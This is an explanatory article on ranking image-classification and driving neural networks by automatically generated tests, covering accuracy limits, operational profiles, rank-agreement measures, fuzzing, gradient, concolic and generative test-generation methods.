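# Ranking deep neural networks by automatically generated tests and safety metrics

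## What it means to rank neural networks by generated tests

Ranking neural networks by generated tests is a way to choose among trained networks that can do the same job. A program generates inputs, and testers run each network on them and rank the networks by how many outputs are wrong. Most of the methods come from image classification and driving, and people now rank language models in much the same way. People who publish these rankings often intend them as safety rankings, but showing that one network is safer than another takes much more evidence than a count of wrong outputs.

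### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

A deep neural network is a function from inputs to outputs that a computer has learned from examples. It consists of layers of small units, the neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up together with a constant. In the most common design it then passes on the sum if it is positive, and zero if it is not. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, write a network of K layers as

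$$f(x) = \phi_K(\phi_{K-1}(\dots\phi_2(x)))$$

with one function φ for each layer after the input. A classifier ends in a list of numbers, one per label, and its answer is the label with the largest number. Training sets the weights. No programmer writes a rule for stop signs, so no reviewer can look for a mistake in that rule, and testing has to do much of the work that code review does for ordinary software. Mathematical proof is the stricter alternative, but the computation is so heavy that, as Huang and colleagues explain, testers of industrial-size networks settle for large sets of test cases and give up the guarantee.

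Suppose a carmaker has to choose among three such networks, A, B and C. Each takes a small picture of a German road sign and returns one of 43 labels. Here, a *model* is a trained network that is one of the candidates. The obvious first step is to compare the models' accuracy on a held-out dataset, which consists of labelled pictures that played no part in training.

*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard collection for these signs, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 12,630 test images. On the benchmark's leaderboard, GTSRB's *Results*, the top two entries score 99.71% and 99.46%, and human volunteers averaged 98.84%. The top two differ by about 32 images, which is less than it sounds because the dataset's makers kept 30 frames of each physical sign as their car drove past it. The test images therefore show only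 421 signs, and one difficult sign can account for most of a 32-image gap. A single overexposed right-of-way sign caused more than 15% of the errors made by the entry now in second place.

Rare errors are even harder to detect. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 20,000 pictures, a test set of 12,630 independent pictures will more often than not contain no instance of it. The footage comes from about ten hours of daytime driving in March, October and November 2010, so the score cannot reflect a weakness that appears only at night.

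A single accuracy figure also averages over categories a buyer may care about separately. In the results of Stallkamp and colleagues, a convolutional network (the usual type for images) scored 98.31% overall, and a random forest, an older method that takes a vote among decision trees, scored 96.14%. On the blue mandatory signs, however, the forest scored higher, 99.27% to 97.18%.

The ranking of models can reverse when the data change. *LaF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports two classifiers of wildlife photographs with held-out accuracies of 75.74% and 76.60%. On photographs from camera traps that were new to both, the first scored 76.82% and the second 65.30%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the new data.

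### The terms of a test

A *test input* is one item given to a model, here a picture, and a *test suite* is a set of test inputs. A *test generator* is a program that alters existing test inputs or creates new ones. For instance, *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests a traffic-sign classifier with 97.6% accuracy on clean GTSRB images by running it on darkened, blurred and overexposed versions of them, and on versions with video transmission errors. Three kinds of alteration at six strengths each (counting "none") make 216 combinations, and each can be applied to the whole test set. There are also ready-made suites, such as CURE-TSR, the dataset used in *From Snow to Rain* (2026). It has about 2.2 million sign images in 14 classes, with 12 kinds of difficult condition at five severities.

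Testing a network requires an *oracle*, a rule or person that determines the correct output for each test input. Test generators usually alter an existing input and reuse its label. For example, a stop sign is still a stop sign after the image is darkened. The label becomes unreliable when the alteration is so strong that a speed limit of 30 might be an 80.

A *valid input* is one that a human expert would recognise as belonging to the task and could confidently label. This definition comes from *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), which notes that a network cannot reject an invalid input. Ordinary software can raise an error when given a negative number to take the square root of, but an animal classifier given a photograph of a car still returns the name of an animal. A valid input need not be realistic, since a heavily edited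 picture of a dog may look unrealistic and still clearly show a dog.

A *failure* is a wrong or unacceptable output on a valid input. The *failure rate* is the share of inputs from a stated source on which a model fails, so it applies only to that source. Arif and colleagues define a robustness score for each combination of alterations as the share of altered inputs that the model still labels correctly. One minus that score is a failure rate for that combination only.

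What connects such rates to life on the road is the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of input occurs when the model is in use. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, put the two together in one formula:

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\} \times O_p(x)$$

The chance that a network fails on a random demand is the sum of O_p(x), the probability that input x turns up in use, over every x for which the network's answer f_N(x) differs from the true answer f(x). The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also uses this quantity. Nobody can check every possible picture, so in practice testers group inputs into kinds and estimate a failure rate for each. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this with many small cells of the input space.

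With two kinds of input the arithmetic fits in a table. The failure rates for A, B and C here are invented.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Darkened pictures | In use, 1% dark | In use, one third dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.55% | 2.00% |
| B | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.61% | 1.07% |
| C | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.72% | 1.47% |

A is the best choice for a car that seldom drives after dusk, but the worst for a delivery van on the late shift. A is better than B only when dark pictures make up less than about 3.2% of what the camera records. Testing on darkened pictures can't show whether a given vehicle is below that threshold, so someone has to measure how often its pictures are dark.

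### Three aims of testing

People test neural networks for different reasons. For software in general, *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two basic kinds of testing. *Debug testing* looks for faults so that developers can remove them. *Operational testing* estimates how reliable a finished program is in use, so the tester has to draw inputs at random from the operational profile, which debug methods tend to ignore.

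Much of the work on test generators for neural networks belongs to debug testing. These generators typically produce adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network gets them wrong. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn that a search that ignores the profile is likely to use its budget on errors that are unrealistic or almost never occur in use.

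Operational testing is conceptually simple but often expensive. The tester collects n random inputs from the field, has someone label them, and estimates accuracy as the share of correct answers. The variance of that estimate is proportional to 1/n, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) give the example of a hospital checking a tumour classifier on its own patients, where one label may require a biopsy. They also argue that testing a network without regard to its operating context is meaningless, since no learning method is better than every other across all possible contexts. That is slightly too strong for ranking, because some pairs of networks have the same order in every context. In the table above, B fails less often than C on both kinds of picture, so B ranks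 above C under any mixture of the two. A and B each fail less often on one kind, so their order is undefined until someone supplies a profile.

*Comparative testing* aims to rank several models. *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name, with a view to developers who must choose among many networks posted online by strangers and have time to label only a few inputs. In a small example from the paper, three models classify four, three and two of six inputs correctly. An input that all three get wrong is useful for debug testing but not for comparison, because it doesn't separate the models. Two other inputs, on which the models score two, one and zero, give the true order but poor estimates of reliability (100%, 50% and 0%, against true accuracies of 67%, 50% and 33%).

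### Measuring how far two rankings agree

We compare two orderings of the same models to check whether a ranking that takes little effort to produce matches one that takes more, or whether this week's ranking matches last week's. Suppose we add a fourth classifier, D. Held-out accuracy gives the order A, B, C, D, and the darkened pictures give B, C, A, D.

*Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of models and checks whether both rankings place the pair the same way round. Pairs on which they agree are concordant, the others discordant. With n models there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and

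$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four models make six pairs:

| Pair | Ahead on held-out accuracy | Ahead on darkened pictures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B | discordant |
| A, C | A | C | discordant |
| A, D | A | A | concordant |
| B, C | B | B | concordant |
| B, D | B | B | concordant |
| C, D | C | C | concordant |

Tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means identical orders and −1 means exact reversal. With only four models, 0.33 is weak evidence of agreement, because nine of the 24 possible orders score at least that high against any given order. A random shuffle would therefore do as well more than a third of the time.

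The formula needs a correction when rankings contain ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a study of language models in which ties are common, uses a variant called tau-b. Tau-b replaces the denominator with $\sqrt{(n_0-n_1)(n_0-n_2)}$, where n₀ is the total number of pairs and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. If A and C had tied on the darkened pictures, there would be four concordant pairs, one discordant and one tied. The plain formula would give 3/6 = 0.5, and tau-b would give 3/√30, about 0.55.

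*Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the number of places a model moves. A drops two places, B and C each rise one, and D stays put, so the squares add up to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Because of the squaring, one model that jumps a long way affects rho more than several that shuffle by a place.

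Both coefficients compare the whole list, but the carmaker will buy only one model. *Top-k overlap* (the Jaccard similarity) compares only the best k models in each ranking. It is the number of models in both top-k sets divided by the number in either. For k = 1 the example scores 0, since A leads one list and B the other. For k = 2 the sets are {A, B} and {B, C}, which share one model out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. For k = 3 it is 1.

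On a set of 20 models that classify Java programs, Hu and colleagues obtained a ranking whose Spearman correlation with the true order was 0.96. But its top-1 overlap was zero, meaning that the model ranked first was not the best one.

### Three questions about any ranking

A ranking may change when the work is repeated on a new sample. Hu and colleagues ranked models from small labelled samples of at most 180 inputs, redrawing each sample 50 times. The standard deviation of the Spearman correlation with the true order reached 0.36, so a ranking from a single sample could look excellent or poor by luck. For the traffic signs, a fair repetition would use new physical signs, since thirty more frames of the same sign add little new information.

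Repeatability is easy to check but can easily be mistaken for correctness. *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies* (2021) compares four recommender models. Twenty runs with random sampling gave scores that agreed to three decimal places, but this agreement could not show whether the sampled scores ranked the models in the same order as the full evaluation they replaced. The study uses Kendall's tau to compare those orders.

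A ranking can mislead readers if its name doesn't match what its tests measure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a test of traffic sign classifiers under changes of brightness, in which standard networks reached only about 50% accuracy. The text describes the dark images as taken at night, but they come from the GTSRB dataset, which Stallkamp and colleagues recorded entirely by day. The drop in accuracy is real, but it applies to dim daytime images, so a table headed "night driving" would mislead a buyer who never saw the footage. Invalid inputs and wrong labels also make a ranking misleading and are harder to notice. So does a neuron coverage score, which measures how much of a network's internals a test suite has exercised, when readers take it for a score of correctness.

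The ranking may not predict harm in use, because how much an error matters depends on the job. GTSRB counts every misclassification equally, so mistaking an 80 limit for a 30 counts no more than confusing two warning signs. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022) describes work with Axis Communications, a camera company whose people-counting software can acceptably miss someone in a funny hat as long as the hourly totals stay about right. In security surveillance, the detector must catch an intruder crawling under the camera. The same detector could therefore rank first for one product and last for the other. Even a well-chosen failure rate describes only the model, and Zhao and colleagues hold that evidence at this level cannot by itself justify a claim about the safety of the whole system.

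### The procedure, step by step

For the carmaker, the work runs in this order:

1. Generate the tests, by darkening, blurring or otherwise altering real sign pictures, or by creating new ones.
2. Check them. People or programs throw out pictures that no expert could label and correct the labels that the alteration has made wrong.
3. Assign tests to models. Either A, B and C all face one suite (shared tests), or the generator attacks each model separately and produces a suite for each (per-model tests).
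4. Score the outcomes, turning failures into rates and rates into an order, with some statement of how uncertain the order is.
5. Weight the errors by how often each kind of input occurs on the road and by how much damage a mistake would do.
6. Validate the ranking by repeating it on fresh tests and comparing it with how the models behave inside a vehicle.

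## Generating tests by altering existing inputs

The easiest way to make new tests is to alter a picture that already has a label and reuse the label. Testers call the starting picture a *seed*. The simplest programs apply the same list of changes to every seed. Others use the network under test to choose the changes. These programs find far more failures, but the number they find depends on their settings as well as on the network.

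### Fixed corruptions

A *corruption* is a standard alteration, such as noise, blur or fog, that imitates bad weather or a bad camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the best-known corruption set, ImageNet-C, in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday pictures. CURE-TSR, the road-sign set with 12 difficult conditions, has a similar design.

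The designers fix such a set before anyone runs a model on it. The carmaker's models A, B and C are therefore tested on the same pictures, so the generator can't cause a gap between their scores, which is a large advantage for ranking. The drawback is that nobody is searching for failures. If B fails only on signs that are both slightly tilted and slightly dim, and the set has no such signs, B's score won't reflect that weakness.

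### Following the gradient

A generator can search faster by using the network's own arithmetic. The *loss* is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label, and the *gradient* lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel changes. Training holds the picture still and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A test generator holds the weights still and adjusts the picture to raise it. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

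$$x' = x + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$$

Here y is the correct label and L is the loss. Every pixel moves up or down by the same amount η, in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and clips the pixels back into a permitted range after each one. Both methods need access to the weights, which a vendor may refuse to give.

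Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, used gradients to set several networks against each other. Their program starts from an unlabelled picture that all the networks put in the same class c. It picks one network j at random and changes the picture so as to raise

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c. For a stop sign and the carmaker's three models, the first term keeps A and C confident that they have a stop sign, and the second makes B less so. The last term raises the output of a neuron n that no test has yet switched on, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same flaw. The two λ values set the balance. Users can also restrict the changes. Under the lighting restriction the program may only brighten or darken the whole picture, and that was enough to make one driving network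 turn right, into the guardrail, on a bend where it had correctly turned left.

The result is a *triggering input*, an input on which two models give different outputs. No one has to label it, because different outputs show that at least one model is wrong. They don't show which one, and the method misses inputs on which both models give the same wrong output.

The number of triggering inputs is a poor basis for a ranking. From 2,000 seeds for each of three handwritten-digit networks, Pei and colleagues found 1,073 differences for LeNet-1, 1,968 for LeNet-4 and 827 for LeNet-5. LeNet-4 had the most, although its held-out accuracy lies between those of the other two. They also point out that tiny changes to one triggering input can produce many more with the same root cause. The count also depends on the λ values. In three trials on the digit networks, switching on the neuron term reduced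 the number of differences from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680 and from 734 to 658.

*DLFuzz* (2018) removed the need for a second network. It compares a network's output on the altered image with the same network's output on the original and counts any difference as an error. If the network misclassifies the original but classifies the altered image correctly, *DLFuzz* counts the correct output as an error. Testers can avoid this by starting only from seed images that the network classifies correctly.

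### A fuzzing loop, step by step

In ordinary software, *fuzzing* means feeding a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs until one crashes it. A coverage-guided fuzzer also keeps any input that makes the program run code no earlier input had reached, and alters that input further. When the program is a neural network, the fuzzer looks for wrong answers instead of crashes and keeps inputs that produce new neuron activity. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) describes TensorFuzz, a tool by Odena and colleagues, as one of the first applications of the idea to neural networks.

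Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, built the version that later work most often copies. It handles pictures in batches, but the logic is easier to follow for one picture and one model, say the carmaker's model A:

1. Choose a seed. The queue starts with sign pictures that A labels correctly, since a picture A already gets wrong needs no search. The chance of choosing an item falls each time the fuzzer uses it, down to a fixed minimum.
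2. Alter it. The program picks at random from eight changes. Four affect pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur, noise) and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing, rotating). A chain of changes may include only one of the moving kind, because several together tend to wreck the picture.
3. Check the size of the change. If it is too large, try another. When the picture has been through a rotation or shift, the program compares it with the original after the same rotation or shift, so that the pixels line up.
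4. Run A on the altered picture and compare the answer with the seed's label.
5. If the answer is wrong, save the picture as a failure. If it is right but the neurons did something new, put the picture back in the queue. Otherwise discard it.
6. Go back to step 1 until the time runs out, which took 24 hours in the DeepHunter experiments.

Altered pictures return to the queue, so small changes can accumulate. A stop sign may be dimmed slightly in one round, rotated in the next and blurred in a third, with A failing only when all three changes are combined.

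TensorFuzz differs in three of these steps. It alters seeds by adding random noise. It judges novelty by how far the network's internal values are from the nearest recorded ones. It chooses each seed from a pool of the five newest items in the queue and one random item.

These four tools are now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and Sui (2026) report in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* that TensorFuzz has not been maintained since 2019 and DeepHunter has no official open-source release, so they had to write their own DeepHunter-style loop for comparison. Researchers still use the fuzzing loop from these tools, and current work is largely about its settings.

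### The label assumption

All of this rests on the assumption that a small change leaves the correct answer as it was. Limits on size are there to make the assumption safe. Testers commonly measure size in two ways. L₀ is the number of pixels that changed, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. Xie and colleagues accept a change in pixel values if

$$L_\infty \le 255 \text{ when } L_0 < \alpha \cdot \text{size}, \qquad L_\infty < \beta \cdot 255 \text{ otherwise}$$

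where size is the number of pixels in the picture and α and β are settings between 0 and 1. Take α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, chosen here for illustration, and a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Up to 20 pixels may then change by any amount. If more than 20 change, none of them may move by 51 or more.

Li, Wong and colleagues (2024) use the same rule in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* and explain why it is hard to set. Too large a change can alter what the picture shows, while too small a change gives a test that hardly differs from its seed. They leave out rotation and the other changes that move pixels because these can make a picture unrecognisable.

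Pixel counts are a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. Fog changes nearly every pixel, but a stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so a strict limit rejects good tests. A few dark pixels in the right place might close the gaps in a 3 and turn a speed limit of 30 into 80, and the rule above would allow it. To avoid rejecting tests like the foggy stop sign, *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) drops the size limit and relies on a list of plausible changes such as fog, rain and motion blur. That suits a study of bad weather, but without a numerical check, someone has to inspect the results afterwards to confirm that the labels are still correct.

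### The symbolic alternative

*Concolic testing* replaces much of the random search with calculation. The name combines "concrete" (running the network on an actual picture) and "symbolic" (reasoning about it with equations). For a given picture, each neuron is either on (its sum is positive) or off. Once that pattern is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear equations. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) runs a picture through the network, finds a neuron that is off but close to switching on, and uses a solver to find the nearest picture that would switch it on while every neuron in the earlier layers stays on or off as before. It treats a new picture as valid if it lies within a set distance of a labelled one, and gives it the same label.

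On handwritten digits, the concolic testing tool activated 97.6% of neurons when distance was measured with L∞, compared with 81–83% for DeepXplore. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the concolic runs had a 12-hour limit. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the solver for small and medium-sized networks and gradient search for large ones.

The concolic results also show that the choice of distance measure can change which network looks weaker. With L∞, 13.93% of the tests exposed an error in the digit network and 0.79% in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With L₀, the figures were 0.53% and 5.59%. The two networks do different jobs, so nobody would choose between them.

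### How the settings change a comparison

The rule for what counts as new behaviour can change which model looks worse, even though it has nothing to do with correctness. Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter under six such rules, with a 24-hour budget each time. The table gives the number of distinct failures, in thousands, for two digit networks (LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) and two CIFAR-10 networks (ResNet-20 and VGG-16).

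| The fuzzer keeps an input if | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a new neuron switches on | 4.7 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.2 |
| a neuron enters a new section of its usual range | 0.6 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| a neuron leaves its usual range in a new way | 2.9 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| a new neuron rises above its usual range | 3.3 | 3.3 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| a new neuron is among the most active | 2.2 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
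| a new neuron is among the least active | 4.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 8.3 |

LeNet-4 has more failures than LeNet-5 under three rules, fewer under two, and the same number under one. ResNet-20 has no failures under the first rule, but only because the search stalled. After 24 batches, no alteration activated a new neuron, so the search added no more images to the queue. Every later test was a single small alteration of an image already in the queue, which wasn't enough to cause an error. The lack of failures under this rule is therefore not a good reason to choose ResNet-20.

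Fuzzed tests can still rank models correctly when all the models run the same tests. Xie and colleagues saved copies of five networks at an early, a middle and a late stage of training. They generated tests against the late copy, kept those it answered correctly, and ran them on the other two. The middle copy scored higher than the early one in all 30 combinations of network and rule for guiding the fuzzer. This was an easy case, since the middle copies had trained for longer and had higher held-out accuracy. The size of the gap depended on the rule. For LeNet-5, it was 2.3 percentage points when the fuzzer looked for newly active neurons and 8.5 when it looked for neurons leaving their usual range. The late copy cannot be ranked this way, because only tests it answered correctly were kept.

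The choice of seeds also matters, and *FuzzInsight* is the most thorough study of it. Vekariya and colleagues combined seven measures of new behaviour with three rules for choosing seeds on four image collections, for a total of 84 set-ups. Each began with every test picture that the network labelled correctly and ran for up to 15,000 rounds. They then measured the share of original seeds that had led to at least one failure. With TensorFuzz's rule, the average was only 7%, because the fuzzer kept returning to its newest pictures. DeepHunter's rule reached 65%. Their own rule, which moves on once the fuzzer has altered an original seed about 100 times, reached 78%. Compared with DeepHunter's rule, it raised the share from 65% to 83% on the GTSRB road signs, but only from 48.1% to 48.8% on house numbers.

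For the carmaker, finding no failures on yield signs is therefore weak evidence if the fuzzer rarely picked one. Choosing seeds from a narrow range also produces a narrow range of failures. When Vekariya and colleagues retrained networks on failures found with TensorFuzz's rule, accuracy on the original test pictures dropped by 21 points on average, but it barely changed when they used failures found with their own rule.

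The measures of new behaviour gave broadly similar coverage and benefit from retraining, but their running times differed much more. A run with the fastest measure, which records how far the network's internal representation of a picture lies from the average for its class, took about 128 minutes on average. A run with the slowest, which splits each neuron's usual range into 1,500 sections, took over 52 hours. A tester therefore loses little by using a faster measure.

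Testing every model for the same number of minutes is also unfair, though less obviously, because a small, fast network faces more altered pictures than a large, slow one and so has more chances to fail. In the one-picture-at-a-time loop that Zhang and Sui rebuilt, the road-sign networks processed about 80 altered pictures a second and a larger photograph classifier about 11. Testing each model on the same number of altered pictures removes this bias.

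Zhang and Sui's main contribution is speed. A graphics processor can run a network on many pictures at once in little more time than it takes to run one, so they rewrote every step of the loop to work on a whole batch. They tested six networks on more than 400 specifications, each consisting of one picture and the range within which its pixel values may change. A *violation* is a picture inside that range that the network labels wrongly. Throughput rose about fivefold on road signs and up to 40-fold on the photograph sets. On road signs, the batch version found 75,208 violations, compared with 19,229 for the old loop. Both had already activated every neuron, so better coverage can't explain the gap.

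The road-sign tests involved three networks and at most 45 specifications, with more than 1,600 violations per specification. At 418 candidates a second, three 60-second runs yield about 75,200 candidates, almost exactly the number of violations. Apparently nearly every candidate was a violation, so the count reflects the fuzzer's speed more than the networks' weakness. Unlike DeepHunter, which sets failures aside, Zhang and Sui's loop returns them to the queue with ten times the weight of a picture that only reaches new neurons. It therefore keeps altering pictures that already fail, which makes further violations more likely.

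Step size also affects the number of violations found. On CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, the version that sets a separate step for each pixel found 59,951 violations when one step covered a tenth of the permitted range and 46,741 when it covered half, using the same networks and specifications.

The choice of alterations can favour a model whose developer has trained it on them. Vekariya and colleagues retrained a road-sign network on its own fuzzed failures, and its average accuracy rose from 1% to 78% on unseen fuzzed pictures but fell by two or three percentage points on ordinary signs. In a ranking based on the same alterations, the retrained network would easily beat the original, even though the original would serve a driver better in clear weather.

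To compare A, B and C fairly, the carmaker has to keep all these settings the same and publish them with the result. It is also safer to count the seeds that led to at least one failure than to count every failure, because a thousand failing variants of one overexposed stop sign then count only once.

### Near the seeds and far from them

Altering seeds is a good way to find weaknesses near inputs that testers already have. If slightly darkening a picture of a bend makes a car steer the wrong way, the car has a real defect, whatever its failure rate. The method also suits security testing, because an attacker can choose inputs that would rarely occur by chance. Pei and colleagues tested three detectors of malicious Android apps and, for each detector, all 2,000 seeds led to inputs on which the detectors disagreed. Their program could only add entries to an app's manifest, the file that lists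 its permissions and components, so the app kept its functions. Some of these additions made a detector classify malware as harmless.

A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence because, as Zhang and Sui note, fuzzing cannot certify that a network is safe. A count of fuzzed failures also doesn't give the failure rate in use, because the fuzzer doesn't draw its inputs from the operational profile.

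The harder limit is that altered inputs stay close to their seeds. Pei and colleagues mention a Tesla on Autopilot that hit a trailer because the system did not recognise it as an obstacle. The trailer was white against a bright sky and sat high off the ground. A fuzzer that starts from pictures of empty roads can brighten the sky, but it will never add a trailer.

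## Generating new inputs with generative models and simulators

To put a trailer on an empty road, a program has to make a new scene. Nearly every random grid of pixels looks like static, so the program needs a way to make plausible inputs, such as a neural network that has learned to produce pictures, a set of drawing rules written for the task, or a driving simulator. Tests made in these ways can differ greatly from any seed, but a poor generator can produce pictures that make a good model look bad.

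### Searching a latent space

A *generative model* is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture like those in its training data. The list is called a *latent vector*, and all possible lists make up the *latent space*. Nearby vectors usually give similar pictures. A small change to the vector might slant a digit or lengthen its tail, whereas a small random change to the pixels only adds specks.

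A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the vector. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) has a generator and a second network trained to distinguish the generator's pictures from real ones, and both improve by training against each other. A *diffusion model* starts from noise and removes it in many small steps, often guided by a written description.

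Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, built a search on a VAE. Take a handwritten 4 that the network under test labels correctly:

1. The encoder turns the picture, i₀, into a vector of 400 numbers.
2. The program makes a population of new vectors by adding random noise to copies of that one.
3. The decoder turns each vector into a picture, and the network under test labels it.
4. The program scores each picture i, where lower is better:

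$$f(i) = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if } N(i) = N(i_0) \\ |E(i) - E(i_0)| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

5. It keeps the vectors with the lowest scores, joins the front part of one to the back part of another to make new ones, and adds a little noise.
6. It goes back to step 3.

Here N is the label from the network under test and E is the encoder's vector. A picture that the network still labels as a 4 gets an infinite score. Among pictures that get a different label, the one most like the original scores best. The search needs only the network's output labels, so it works on a model whose vendor won't reveal the weights. But until some vector changes the label, every score is infinite, so the scores can't guide the search.

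The score also favours ambiguous pictures. The picture closest to a 4 that the network classifies as a 9 may look halfway between the two digits, as one example in *SINVAD* does. Nobody can fairly call that answer wrong, so generated tests need the checks in the next section.

The same search can compare two networks if the score is changed. Kang and colleagues multiply the distance by a factor that shrinks as one network's confidence in the original label rises and the other's falls. On images of house numbers, this search found inputs on which two networks of different designs disagreed. A later tool, DiffGAN, uses a GAN to search for such disagreements.

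Their *class escape rate* is easier to use for ranking. It is the share of attempts in which the search turns a picture of one class into something the network assigns to another chosen class. To test the measure, they mixed up more and more of the 0 and 1 labels in the training data. The escape rate between those digits rose early, while the error rate on ordinary test pictures hardly changed until the mixing was heavy. The carmaker could measure how often the same search turns a 30 limit into an 80 for A, B and C. If all three start from the same pictures and get the same search budget, a higher rate is a reason to worry about that confusion.

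### Moving the control points of a drawing

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) generates inputs from explicit rules, whereas a VAE has to learn from examples what a digit looks like. The paper's tool, DeepJanus, represents a handwritten digit as a chain of smooth curves, each shaped by a few control points. Moving one point slightly bends the stroke but leaves it looking like a pen stroke. DeepJanus then converts the curves back into pixels. For a road, the control points define the centre line, and DeepJanus rejects roads that cross themselves or run outside a fixed square.

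DeepJanus looks for pairs of very similar inputs, m₁ and m₂, one of which the model handles correctly and the other not. It starts from two copies of a seed, moves a control point in one of them, and keeps altering pairs to serve two goals:

$$\max\; \text{spars}(x, A) - k\,\text{dist}(m_1, m_2) \qquad\qquad \min\; \text{eval}(m_1)\cdot \text{eval}(m_2)$$

The function eval is positive when the model behaves correctly and negative when it fails. For digits, it is the confidence in the right label minus the highest confidence in any other label. For driving, it is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. The product of the two members' eval values is negative when the pair straddles the boundary. The program then sets it to −1, so a pair doesn't score better if its failing member fails by more. The other goal rewards pairs whose members are close to each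 other (dist) but far from the pairs already in the archive A (spars). The constant k balances these two terms.

Generating new inputs suits ranking because it shows how unusual an input must be before a model fails. Riccio and Tonella compared a digit-recognition network with 99.11% held-out accuracy to a poorly trained one with 84.34%. Shown 90 images that made each network fail, people recognised the intended digit in 69 of the better network's images and 82 of the poorer one's, and were much surer of their answers for the poorer one's.

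The driving result was clearer. It compared a better driving model, trained on 30 varied roads, with a poorer one, trained on a single wavy road. The better model failed almost entirely on roads with bends tighter than American highway guidelines allow. Only 1 of its 142 failing roads met the guidelines, compared with 56 of 229 for the poorer model.

They also measured the average distance between the failing digits and a plain reference digit. With DeepJanus, it was 10.60 for the better network and 10.33 for the poorer one, a small but statistically reliable difference. With DLFuzz, which alters pixels, the figures were 9.89 and 9.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DLFuzz therefore failed to separate two networks whose accuracies differed by 15 percentage points. DeepJanus did separate them, but this was an easy pair, and the result doesn't show that DeepJanus could rank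 three good sign classifiers.

### A map of worst cases

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same curves and roads but sorts the results into a map whose axes are features a person can understand, such as how bold or how tilted a digit is. Each cell holds the worst case found for that combination of features, or the input that came closest to failing if none has failed.

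The program places a varied set of seeds on the map. It then picks a filled cell at random and moves a control point of the input in that cell to make a new input. The new input goes into the cell it belongs to if that cell is empty or holds a less severe case. Choosing cells at random stops the search from spending all its time on the worst failure so far.

People have to choose the axes. Three of the researchers rated 630 digits on four features and looked for formulas that matched their ratings. The total gap between segments of a digit had a correlation of 0.90 with its discontinuity rating, and the number of light pixels had a correlation of 0.67 with boldness. The best formula for smoothness had a correlation of only 0.05, so they dropped that feature.

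The number of failures found depended heavily on the choice of axes. In one-hour runs against the same digit network, which was 99.8% accurate on ordinary test digits, DeepHyperion found an average of 7,292 failures with tilt and boldness as axes, but 1,163 with tilt and discontinuity. DeepJanus found 43 in that network, though it was looking for well-separated pairs.

The carmaker would do better to compare maps. If A fails in the dark, tilted cells and B only in the very faint ones, the maps show a difference that a total would not. The maps need the same axes and cell boundaries, which takes some care because DeepHyperion extends a map whenever it finds a new extreme value. Zohdinasab and colleagues also compute the share of generated inputs in each cell that fail. The program makes new inputs mainly by altering earlier worst cases, so this share is not the failure rate on random inputs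 of that kind.

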